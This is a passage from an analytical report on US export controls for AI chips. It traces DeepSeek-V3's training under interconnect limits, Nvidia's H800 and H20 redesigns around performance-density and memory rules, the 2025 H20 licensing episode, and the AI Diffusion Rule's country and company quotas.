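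DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router inside the model picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its weights for every token.

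The saving requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek distributed each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to be sent to the chips that held their experts and the results sent back. This took about as long as the computation. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's first response was to avoid tensor parallelism during training, because it was inefficient over the H800's reduced NVLink. Companies often use tensor parallelism to fit a large model into memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. For example, it discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

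DeepSeek then overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation. It arranged its chips in a 16-stage assembly line and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that sends batches of text through the line from both ends. While a chip computes on one batch, it sends and receives data for another. If computing and communicating each take one second, doing them in turn takes two seconds and doing them together takes about one. The method requires every chip to hold two copies of its part of the model. The chips had enough memory for this because DeepSeek had spread the experts across so many of them.

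Another technique reduced the traffic between servers. In practice InfiniBand gave each chip about 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and NVLink gave it about 160. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek put 32 of each layer's experts on each server and restricted every token to experts on at most four servers. The sending chip passed a single copy to each of those servers, and NVLink carried it to the right chips. The four-server limit changed the model itself, because the router could no longer always select the eight experts with the highest scores.

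DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data sent between chips. Chips sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the traffic in that direction, but returned the results at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. The round trip therefore took three bytes per number instead of four.

Finally, DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code to move the data, and set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks, or 15%, to run it. Matrix units provide most of the chip's speed, and the ones in those 20 blocks sat idle.

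The combination worked well. In tests on the full cluster, Zhao and colleagues measured a utilisation of 43.7%, close to the 40% in the earlier H100 example. This figure slightly overstates utilisation, because they compared the chips' output with their 16-bit peak, while most of the multiplications ran at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. The chips were also idle for about a tenth of each training step, waiting for work to reach them along the assembly line.

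### What the $5.6 million covers

The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. The main stage, in which the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens over about 54 days, used 2.664 million of these. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000.

DeepSeek multiplied the total GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and got $5.576 million. This estimates the cost of renting the chips for the successful run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. It also omits salaries, the purchase of the cluster, and the development of the DeepSeek R1 reasoning model that supplied material for the final tuning.

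The $5.576 million figure is a poor guide to the effect of export controls because it counts only chip time, while the slow links between chips mostly created extra engineering work for DeepSeek.

The run was also small by the standards of the largest American projects. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of what 10,000 H100s would perform in 90 days at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because its design needs so little arithmetic per token, which would have saved money on H100s as well.

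### Was interconnect the wrong thing to limit?

In October 2023, before DeepSeek-V3 existed, BIS wrote that certain additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had controlled. It cited press reports, public comments and intelligence, but published no measurements. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the interconnect test, but the new text of 3A090 did not contain it. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to subject a data-centre chip to control, and BIS added a limit on performance density for smaller chips. The A800 and H800 were both above 4,800, so Nvidia could no longer sell them to Chinese customers, as Hetzner reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023).

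CSIS agrees that BIS had put too much weight on interconnect speed, partly because makers could understate the speed of their links or sell chips whose speed customers could raise afterwards. Understatement was possible because the rule relied on figures in makers' own manuals, but the rule explicitly covered chips that customers could reprogram. Nvidia had no need to cheat, because its chips remained very good even after it slowed the links.

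DeepSeek's design provides better evidence for the same conclusion. The limit forced Nvidia to slow down NVLink, which joined only the eight chips inside each server. Data travelled between servers over InfiniBand, at a small fraction of the 600-gigabyte-per-second limit. The limit therefore mainly affected connections among eight chips, although the theory behind it was about networking thousands. DeepSeek fitted every server with eight fast InfiniBand adapters to make up for the weaker NVLink.

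InfiniBand was the bottleneck for this traffic, and even the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth left capacity to spare. A token sent to four servers uses an average of two experts on each. DeepSeek calculated that NVLink could reach 3.2 experts per server without adding any delay, so the model could have used 13 experts per token instead of eight.

The counterargument is that DeepSeek had to do a lot of work to reach that position. It gave up tensor parallelism and 15% of each chip's processor blocks, restricted its router, and rewrote its communication code. Companies with H100s could use simpler methods. On this view, the limit did put Chinese companies at a disadvantage, which DeepSeek's unusually good engineers kept small but others may have felt in full.

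It is hard to establish how much the limit added to DeepSeek's costs, because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison. The lost processor blocks allow a rough estimate. If they slowed the whole run by 15%, they added about $800,000 at DeepSeek's rental price. That probably overstates the limit's effect, since a cluster of H100s would also have needed some of its processor blocks to pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink. DeepSeek also published DualPipe and its communication code for anyone to use, so not every laboratory would have to pay for the engineering again, and the added cost was bound to shrink as Chinese engineers learned to work around slow links.

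Interconnect can still matter a great deal in other cases. A model that uses all of its weights for every token may depend more on tensor parallelism, which would make a slow NVLink a greater handicap. DeepSeek expected its methods to keep working for larger models as long as the ratio of computation to communication stayed the same, but it demonstrated them on only 2,048 chips, when the largest companies were using tens or hundreds of thousands.

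Fast links also help when a finished mixture-of-experts model is serving users. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system whose chips exchange data over InfiniBand could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user. The theoretical maximum is about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips by NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Counting both directions, those links run at three times the 2022 limit. If BIS had kept an interconnect limit alongside a separate limit on processing, the interconnect limit would have become more useful as mixture-of-experts models spread and NVLink began to connect whole racks of chips.

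The evidence therefore counts against how BIS used interconnect speed more than against measuring it at all. BIS set the limit at the speed of the A100's links, which left enough bandwidth for efficient training, and it did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips below that threshold. The slower links did reduce training efficiency, but the loss was small compared with the threefold gain in arithmetic speed that Chinese buyers got by moving from the A100 to the H800.

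The supply of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but installed only a little over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They do not say which, but the ban on H800 sales from late 2023 is an obvious candidate. With eight times as many chips, even at somewhat lower utilisation, DeepSeek could have finished the same training run in little more than a week.

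## Performance density, the H20 and the addition of memory limits, 2023 to 2025

BIS rewrote its chip limits in October 2023, a year after introducing them. It dropped the interconnect condition, which had let Nvidia keep selling the H800 in China, and added limits on performance density (TPP divided by die area). Depending on its TPP and performance density, a data-centre chip bound for China could now need a full licence, which officials would normally refuse, or only advance notice to BIS, or neither.

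The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the limits as two paragraphs of entry 3A090:

- Licence (3A090.a): a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- Notice (3A090.b): a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

A seller who gave notice had to wait 25 days while BIS and other agencies decided whether to object. The table combines the two paragraphs.

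| TPP | Density under 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notice | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notice | Notice | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The highest density limit is just under the A100's density of 6.0, much as the 2022 limit of 4,800 was just under the A100's TPP.

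### What density is meant to measure

BIS added performance density because a buyer could otherwise get around a TPP limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". This was its first attempt to answer the aggregation objection in the definition of a controlled chip.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but could not do so with TPP alone. Discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which the government did not want to control, also score above 1,600. Performance density separates old chips from new ones because newer manufacturing processes fit more transistors into each square millimetre. A new chip therefore generally does more arithmetic in the same area, uses less energy per operation and trains a model at lower cost.

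Under a density limit, a buyer can therefore still get the same computing power but has to pay more for it. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on 814 square millimetres of silicon. To assemble the same TPP from chips with a density just under 3.2, a buyer needs about 4,950 square millimetres, or six times as much silicon, along with more boards and more electricity.

BIS also blocked some obvious workarounds. According to CSET, exporters must calculate TPP and density for everything on a circuit board together, so a maker gains nothing by splitting a chip into several small ones and mounting them side by side. The area used to calculate density includes only modern logic dies, so a maker cannot lower the density by adding a large, cheap die from an older factory or stacks of memory.

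### Testing the limits

In *Wafer Wars*, published a week after the rule, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) predicted that Nvidia would be unable to design another chip for China. They thought the density limits would force it back to something like the V100 of 2017. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of about 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.5, so it needs neither a licence nor notice. They also thought BIS had ruled out padding a chip with blank silicon.

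However, the rule counts idle silicon, because the area in the formula is the whole area of each modern logic die, whether or not every part of it works. A maker can therefore lower a fast chip's density by switching off many of its arithmetic units. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 has a density below 3.2 if its die is larger than 750 square millimetres, as the H100's is. Going above 2,400 without giving notice is much harder, because the density must then be under 1.6. That takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of die area, nearly twice the largest single die that a lithography machine can print.

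Sixteen days after their prediction, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The table compares them with the L4, a small data-centre chip that the new rule covered.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimetres) | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.2 | None |
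| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | None |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |

The L20 and H20 have large dies and reduced arithmetic performance. The L2 has a density well above 3.2, but its TPP is under 1,600, where the density limits don't apply. Nvidia only had to make it about 20% slower than the L4.

The lower limit of 1,600 TPP still lets buyers combine many weaker chips. Anyone in China could buy L2s, and on paper ten of them nearly match an H100. They have about the same total TPP, and since each can move 300 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, together they reach 3.0 terabytes per second, close to the H100's 3.35.

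In practice, the ten chips would lose much of their combined performance when they worked on one problem. If nine chips in a three-by-three grid share a large matrix multiplication, each has to fetch a third of the rows of one matrix and a third of the columns of the other. Together they fetch three times as much data as a single chip doing the whole job. Data that would have stayed inside an H100 also has to travel between boards. Because the L2 has no NVLink, it sends this data through a PCIe slot at 64 gigabytes per second, a fourteenth of the H100's NVLink speed. The L2 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so any large model has to be split across several chips. Ten L2s could run ten copies of a small model well, but they would be poorly suited to training a large one.

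That weakness comes from the L2's design, and BIS did not require it. After dropping the interconnect condition, BIS no longer limited how fast a chip under 1,600 could communicate or read its memory. A maker could give such a chip fast links and memory, although the circuits for them would take up much of a small die and raise the cost of each unit of arithmetic.

The limits also covered chips that few people had worried about. Patel and colleagues were surprised that the L4 was included, because even supporters of tough controls had not asked for a limit that low. CSET later found that a few new high-performance CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, also exceeded the thresholds, but it could not tell whether BIS had intended this. The density limits therefore restricted some weak chips unnecessarily and still failed to restrict the H20, a much stronger chip.

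### How Nvidia made the H20

Nvidia built the H20 on the H100's die. The H20 has 41% fewer cores than the H100 but does 85% less matrix arithmetic per second, so Nvidia must have slowed the remaining matrix units as well as switching some cores off. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its performance density of 2.9 is about 9% below the 3.2 limit.

Nvidia kept or improved the features that the rule did not measure. The H20 has the same interconnect speed as the H100 and 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the standard H100. Its TPP and performance density are close to the V100's, but it has more than four times the V100's memory bandwidth and three times its interconnect bandwidth.

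The density limit was meant to make it expensive to leave most of a die's arithmetic unused, but silicon is a small part of the price of an AI chip. A wafer holds about 60 dies of this size, and industry estimates put the price of a wafer from this generation of factories at under $20,000. A die therefore costs about $300, while the H20 sold for around $12,000. Nvidia could also have used dies with too many defects to sell as H100s. The limit had a larger indirect effect. TSMC's capacity was scarce, and IFP argues that every H20 took the place of a better chip for an American or allied customer. This hurt those customers more than the Chinese buyer.

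### The H20 and the H100 at work

Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, so that the whole model occupies 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip. To write one token, the chip reads every weight once and performs about 140 billion operations. At 8 bits the H20 does 296 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 1,980 trillion. Dividing the work by each chip's peak speed gives these minimum times:

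| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the weights once | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
| Do the arithmetic for one token | 0.47 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Do the arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt | 1.9 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

With a single user, almost all the time per token is spent reading the weights. The H20 can generate at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48. The H100's arithmetic is nearly seven times as fast, but that saves less than half a millisecond of the about 20 milliseconds each token takes.

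Serving several users at once changes the result, because one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. The H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users, and above about 44 the H100 is faster. This estimate leaves out the cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip keeps for each conversation and rereads for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, the cache for a 4,000-token conversation takes about 0.65 gigabytes at 8 bits. After loading the weights, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for about 15 such conversations, so it runs out of memory before its faster arithmetic can help. The H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for about 40. Companies reduce this problem by spreading a model over several chips, which is one reason the H20's advantage in practice is closer to 20% than these figures suggest.

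The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process a long document in a prompt before it starts generating an answer, and it has the same disadvantage in training.

The handicap slows training on H20s but does not rule it out. *Whack-a-Chip* cites Hunyuan-Large, a model released in November 2024 by the Chinese company Tencent, which says in the model's public code repository that it used H20s. IFP points out that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adjusting a finished model, so the repository is weak evidence about the main training run. IFP's estimate of the training time is more informative. IFP puts the model's training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's, and calculates that 2,700 H20s would need four to nine months. A company with 10,000 H20s could finish in a few weeks to a little over two months.

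Training a model now also involves generating text. IFP describes how companies use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempted answers and learns from the ones that succeed. BIS had chosen its 2023 limits to catch chips useful for training, but for this part of training the H20 was at least as good as the chip it replaced.

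Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. IFP estimates that Nvidia made at least a million of them in 2024. Quartz reports that Nvidia earned $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong in its 2025 financial year, about 13% of its revenue. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips.

The computing power of that order depends on how it is measured. IFP, counting chips, called it more than six times the size of Colossus, the largest AI cluster of the time, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips. By memory bandwidth, the order equalled nearly 1.6 million H100s. By TPP, the only one of these measures the export rule used, it equalled about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, because the chips in Colossus were much faster at arithmetic.

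### The December 2024 control on memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. In December 2024 BIS began to control it, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters had to comply by December 31. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

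Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the memory package or stack

The H100, for instance, gets its 3.35 terabytes per second from five stacks, or 670 gigabytes per second from each. If a stack covers about 120 square millimetres, its bandwidth density is 5.6, nearly three times the limit. As with processors, BIS divides by area because makers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth per stack by selling smaller stacks, and customers could have used more of them.

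The control targeted Chinese chip makers. Huawei could design a processor and have it made in China, but it depended on foreign companies for memory. BIS published the control in a package that also covered chip-making equipment and added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the package as consistent with the reasons for the 2022 and 2023 rules, which included cutting China off from advanced AI chips.

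Patel and colleagues reported in October 2023 that Chinese companies had already stockpiled millions of HBM units that year from the South Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung. According to IFP, news of the planned control leaked almost six months before it took effect, and Huawei used the time to store a year's supply. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that Chinese memory makers were already producing HBM2, an older generation, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. The control could still make Chinese AI chips scarcer, but only after the stockpiles ran down.

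The memory control did not affect the H20. BIS exempted memory already packaged with a processor, because such a product counts as a chip and is subject to the limits on TPP and density. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep parts from Huawei, since it is impractical to move the memory from an H20 to another processor. But it meant that a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy fast memory from Samsung could buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20. The control kept the company from building a rival to the H20, but it did not need one while Nvidia was selling the H20.

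IFP proposed two ways to close this gap. BIS could control any data-centre chip whose HBM would need a licence if sold separately, or it could add a memory bandwidth limit to the existing limits on TPP and density. The first option would reuse an existing definition, while BIS could adjust the second more easily as technology changed. IFP preferred whichever option BIS could keep up to date.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

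On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the requirement a week later and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The eventual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials.

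The *Financial Times* reported more precise criteria, which Intel had passed on to its Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- an input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Its NVLink and PCIe connections together carry 1,028 gigabytes per second, which is within the limit on input and output bandwidth. The limit on the sum of the two prevents a maker from designing a chip just under both separate limits. The L20, with 864 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and no NVLink, is below all three limits and could still be sold freely.

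These criteria did not appear in entry 3A090. BIS can tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence. This is much faster than writing a rule, but other companies and the public may not know what the limits are. Nine months later, Del Sozzo and colleagues correctly wrote that the published limits still did not cover memory size or bandwidth.

The legal basis for restricting the H20 was a rule about whole systems. The government told Nvidia it was worried that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and IFP had raised the same concern shortly before Nvidia's disclosure. American rules forbid sales of many chips below the 3A090 limits if the buyer will use them in a supercomputer in China. A system counts as a supercomputer if it can perform 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. An H20 performs 74 trillion operations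 per second at 32 bits, so IFP calculated that about 2,700 of them would reach the threshold, and they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet. To stay within the rule, the three companies would have had to split their order among nearly 500 separate clusters.

IFP's figure of 74 trillion is for a shortened format that Nvidia calls TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision. At full 32-bit precision, the H20 does 44 trillion operations per second, so a supercomputer would take about 4,500 chips. The conclusion still holds, because the order would have filled nearly 300 clusters of that size. Companies also seldom build many small clusters when they could build a few large ones.

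BIS used a limit on aggregate computing power to stop the H20, which complied with every per-chip limit. That rule had been in force since 2022, but a seller breaks it only if the seller knows, or has good reason to suspect, what the customer will build. Nvidia had sold the H20 for over a year without treating large orders as a problem.

### Back on sale

The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His ranking was reasonable by arithmetic speed, but the H20 was better at generating text than the H100, which the government still barred Nvidia from selling to China.

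In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD agreed to the same terms for a similar chip, the MI308. IFP interpreted Trump's remarks that month as a sign that his administration might stop trying to keep the largest possible lead in computing power. It estimated the US lead over China in AI supercomputers at about five to one.

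Unlike a threshold, a revenue share puts a price on computing power and leaves the amount unlimited. If Nvidia had passed on the whole 15%, the price of a $12,000 H20 would have risen 18%, to about $14,100. A dollar spent on H20s already bought only about a fifth as much TPP as a dollar spent on Nvidia's best chip, so the increase would hardly have changed what a Chinese company could build.

Few of the licensed chips reached China. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended in July, and total H20 sales of about $50 million in the following quarter. After August, Chinese policy restricted H20 sales more than US policy did.

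### Does adding parameters repair the method?

The best technical case for limiting more chip parameters comes from two computer architects at Princeton, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*. They searched for chip designs that complied with the rules but ran language models well. Compared with a restricted chip, their best compliant designs processed prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster. The limits therefore allowed a whole range of such designs, not just Nvidia's H20.

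Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently on a real workload. In the same study, Ning and Wentzlaff found that adding limits on a chip's architecture made the range of possible performance up to 42.4 times narrower. They also showed how a rule could describe gaming chips by features that make them inherently poor at AI. BIS could then stop relying on whether a company had "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres, a test that depends partly on the company's advertising.

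BIS would also have to revise a limit on memory bandwidth less often than a limit on arithmetic to keep the same gap between the limit and the best chips, because memory bandwidth grows more slowly. A bandwidth limit set at the level of today's best chip would still be about 43% of the best chip's bandwidth in four years, compared with about 14% for a limit on 16-bit arithmetic.

Critics can reply that Nvidia has redesigned its chips around every version of the rule so far, first by slowing the links between chips and then by reducing arithmetic performance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, 2 gigabytes per second below the limit that Intel had described. *Whack-a-Chip* takes its title from this pattern and cites it as a reason to abandon hardware thresholds, since better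 software keeps making permitted chips more useful.

Nvidia did design chips to fall just below the limits, but this proves less than the critics claim. Companies will design products just below any limit, and that is a problem only if those products can still do what the government wanted to prevent, as the H800 and H20 could. Limiting a chip's arithmetic, memory and links together leaves its maker much less to exploit. The RTX 6000D had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, so it would be about a third as fast at generating text for a few users. In that respect, Nvidia's redesign was the result the limit was supposed to produce.

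The delay in restricting the H20 did more damage than the choice of parameters. Patel and colleagues published the H20's advantage over the H100 on November 9, 2023, before Nvidia had begun mass production. The government acted 17 months later, when about a million H20s were already in China. IFP says AI engineers had known for almost a year that inference chips were important, and it recommended that the government set up an internal technical team to spot such changes earlier. A rule with the right parameters in early 2024 would have prevented most of those sales.

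Per-chip limits do not restrict how many chips a customer buys, and memory bandwidth is especially easy to accumulate by buying more. Three RTX 6000Ds have slightly more of it than one H20. If a model fits on a single chip, the owner can run a separate copy on each chip and send different users to different copies, with no traffic between the chips. Slow communication hampers training on many weak chips but hardly affects serving many users this way. A memory limit therefore makes each chip less useful and each answer slower, but a company can still serve more people by buying more chips.

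## Quotas by country and company in the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It rationed AI chips by their total computing power. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the rule's caps on exports to most of the world unprecedented.

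The earlier limits rested on the view that even a few advanced chips would help the Chinese military. The new rule mainly covered countries that BIS was willing to supply with some chips, but not enough to train the most advanced models, so it had to limit quantity. BIS also wanted to stop chips from reaching China through these countries, where Chinese companies had been buying them through subsidiaries.

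### Which countries faced a quota

The rule required a licence to send any 3A090.a chip (the category that already needed a full licence for China) anywhere in the world. It then treated countries in three ways:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States and 18 other countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in these countries without a licence. They had to promise not to pass them on to anyone outside the group.
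- **Arms-embargoed countries.** Nothing changed for China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, or for Macau.
- **Everyone else.** The remaining countries faced quotas. They ranged "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put it.

The quotas therefore did not apply to China, whose companies could still buy as many H20s as they could afford until April 2025.

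### The quotas in chips

BIS expressed the quotas in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a quota of 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,700 H100s. Most of the other quotas also convert to nearly round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials chose a number of H100s and then converted it to TPP.

| Provision | TPP (millions) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
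| Reporting level for buyers in allied countries | 253 | 16,000 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, late 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The low-volume exception let a company in a capped country buy up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $51 million at roughly $30,000 each, without a licence. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country had used up its allocation and would refuse after that. The United States could double the allocation of a country whose government gave it sufficient security assurances.

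Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, which gave them easier access if they accepted security checks. A company based in a capped country could seek national status, which gave it a separate quota in each country where BIS approved it. BIS set these quotas about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. BIS allowed them to put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed the equivalent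 of 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's country allocation.

The reporting level of 253 million TPP applied to buyers in allied countries. Every buyer had to give the seller a written promise about how it would use the chips, but the seller had to forward the promise to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP. The regulation, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave no period over which to add up the deliveries. BIS did not explain the figure, but it equals the combined TPP of about 16,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these would take about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute that the rule used to define the most advanced models.

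### What counting total TPP fixes

The computer limits of the 1990s failed partly because customers could join permitted machines together after delivery. A quota avoids this problem because it counts chips when they are sold, regardless of how the customer connects them later.

A quota on total TPP also removes much of the incentive to redesign a chip. The low-volume exception's 26.9 million TPP allows 1,700 H100s or about 5,400 A100s, which have the same total arithmetic speed. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100 and would have used as much of the quota, so Nvidia would have gained nothing by slowing the links between its chips.

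Better hardware makes a per-chip threshold obsolete but not a quota, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. The quota still needs revising as training runs grow, so BIS planned to raise the national validated quota every quarter until it reached eight times its original size in 2027. That is growth of about 2.8 times a year, slower than the 4.2 times McGuire estimates for training compute. The country allocation did not grow. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded soon after the rule came out, that exponential improvement eventually crosses any fixed line. He thought BIS would have to keep reassessing the limits according to how dangerous AI turned out to be.

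The rule also set a compute threshold for exporting model weights, which, unlike the chip quotas, could rise without a new rule. BIS required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A model was exempt if training it took less compute than would be needed to match the best openly published model, so the threshold would have risen as published models improved.

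### What a quota inherits from the chip threshold

The rule measured quotas in total TPP, so they ignored anything TPP leaves out, such as memory bandwidth. A country could use the same allocation for 50,000 H100s or 50,000 H200s, although the H200 has more memory bandwidth. Quotas could also encourage the kind of redesign that produced the H20, since a chip with lower arithmetic performance and the same memory uses up less of the allocation.

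TPP could also overstate the computing power a country could buy under its quota. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a B300 has about 3.5 times the TPP of an H100, so a country with a quota meant to equal 50,000 H100s could buy about 14,000 B300s. But the B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. A company training at 8 bits on all of those chips would get only as much computing power as about 33,000 H100s provide.

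A larger gap was that the quotas covered only chips in category 3A090.a. Rhodium Group noted that the H20 and other chips below the control line did not count. About 334,000 H20s have the same TPP as a full country allocation, and Nvidia made roughly three times that many in 2024. A buyer in a capped country could have bought H20s on top of its quota without asking BIS.

Nvidia could have made a chip twice as fast as the H20 in arithmetic that used none of the quota. An H100 cut to a TPP of 4,799 would have had a performance density of 5.90, just under the 5.92 at which category 3A090.a begins. With one more point of TPP, the chip would have counted in full, so a redesign could reduce quota use only by taking a chip out of that category.

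BIS already knew that memory and clustering mattered. In the same rule, it required companies to give notice of sales of less powerful chips to China, stating each chip's memory bandwidth and the total TPP of any cluster it would join. One of its review criteria was a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second. The H20 has four times that bandwidth but was exempt from the notice requirement.

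### A country cap without a national total

The country allocation covered only the chips that BIS licensed, and sales under the low-volume exception needed no licence. If ten companies in one country each bought the 1,700 H100s a year that the exception allowed, they would have 51,000 after three years without using any of the country's allocation of 50,000. BIS set no limit on how many companies could do this.

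The exception let each "ultimate consignee", which the rule defined as the entity that owned the chips, buy up to 1,700 H100s a year, so owners could have bought more by setting up new companies. The exception barred companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, but a smuggler could have used local front companies to hide that connection.

National validated end users also had quotas outside the country allocation, and several could operate in the same country. In 2027, two of them could together have had 640,000 H100s. A country's total therefore depended on how many companies BIS validated, how many others used the low-volume exception, and how much American cloud companies built there.

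This was partly deliberate. BIS wanted the small allocation for each country to push large buyers into the validated schemes, where it could impose security conditions. It also wanted ordinary small purchases to continue with little paperwork, and it said the low-volume limit was well below what the most advanced models required.

That was true of the largest models, since 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But in about 64 days they could perform the 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, which had come out less than a month before the rule. A company with DeepSeek's skill could therefore have trained a model comparable to the leading American ones of 2024 on one year's exempt purchases.

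The country allocation was also less restrictive than it looked. BIS said the allocation would let companies develop any model short of the frontier. The rule did not divide it among buyers, so one company could in principle have taken all of it. With 50,000 H100s in one cluster, that company would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

### Counting and checking the chips

An exporter can apply a per-chip threshold by checking a data sheet. Enforcing a quota also requires knowing how many chips the buyer already has, including those from other sellers. BIS planned to track the country allocations through purchase orders attached to licence applications, and to publish running totals. For low-volume sales, each buyer had to certify that the new order would keep it within its annual limit, and the seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days. Sales through distributors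 did not qualify for this procedure.

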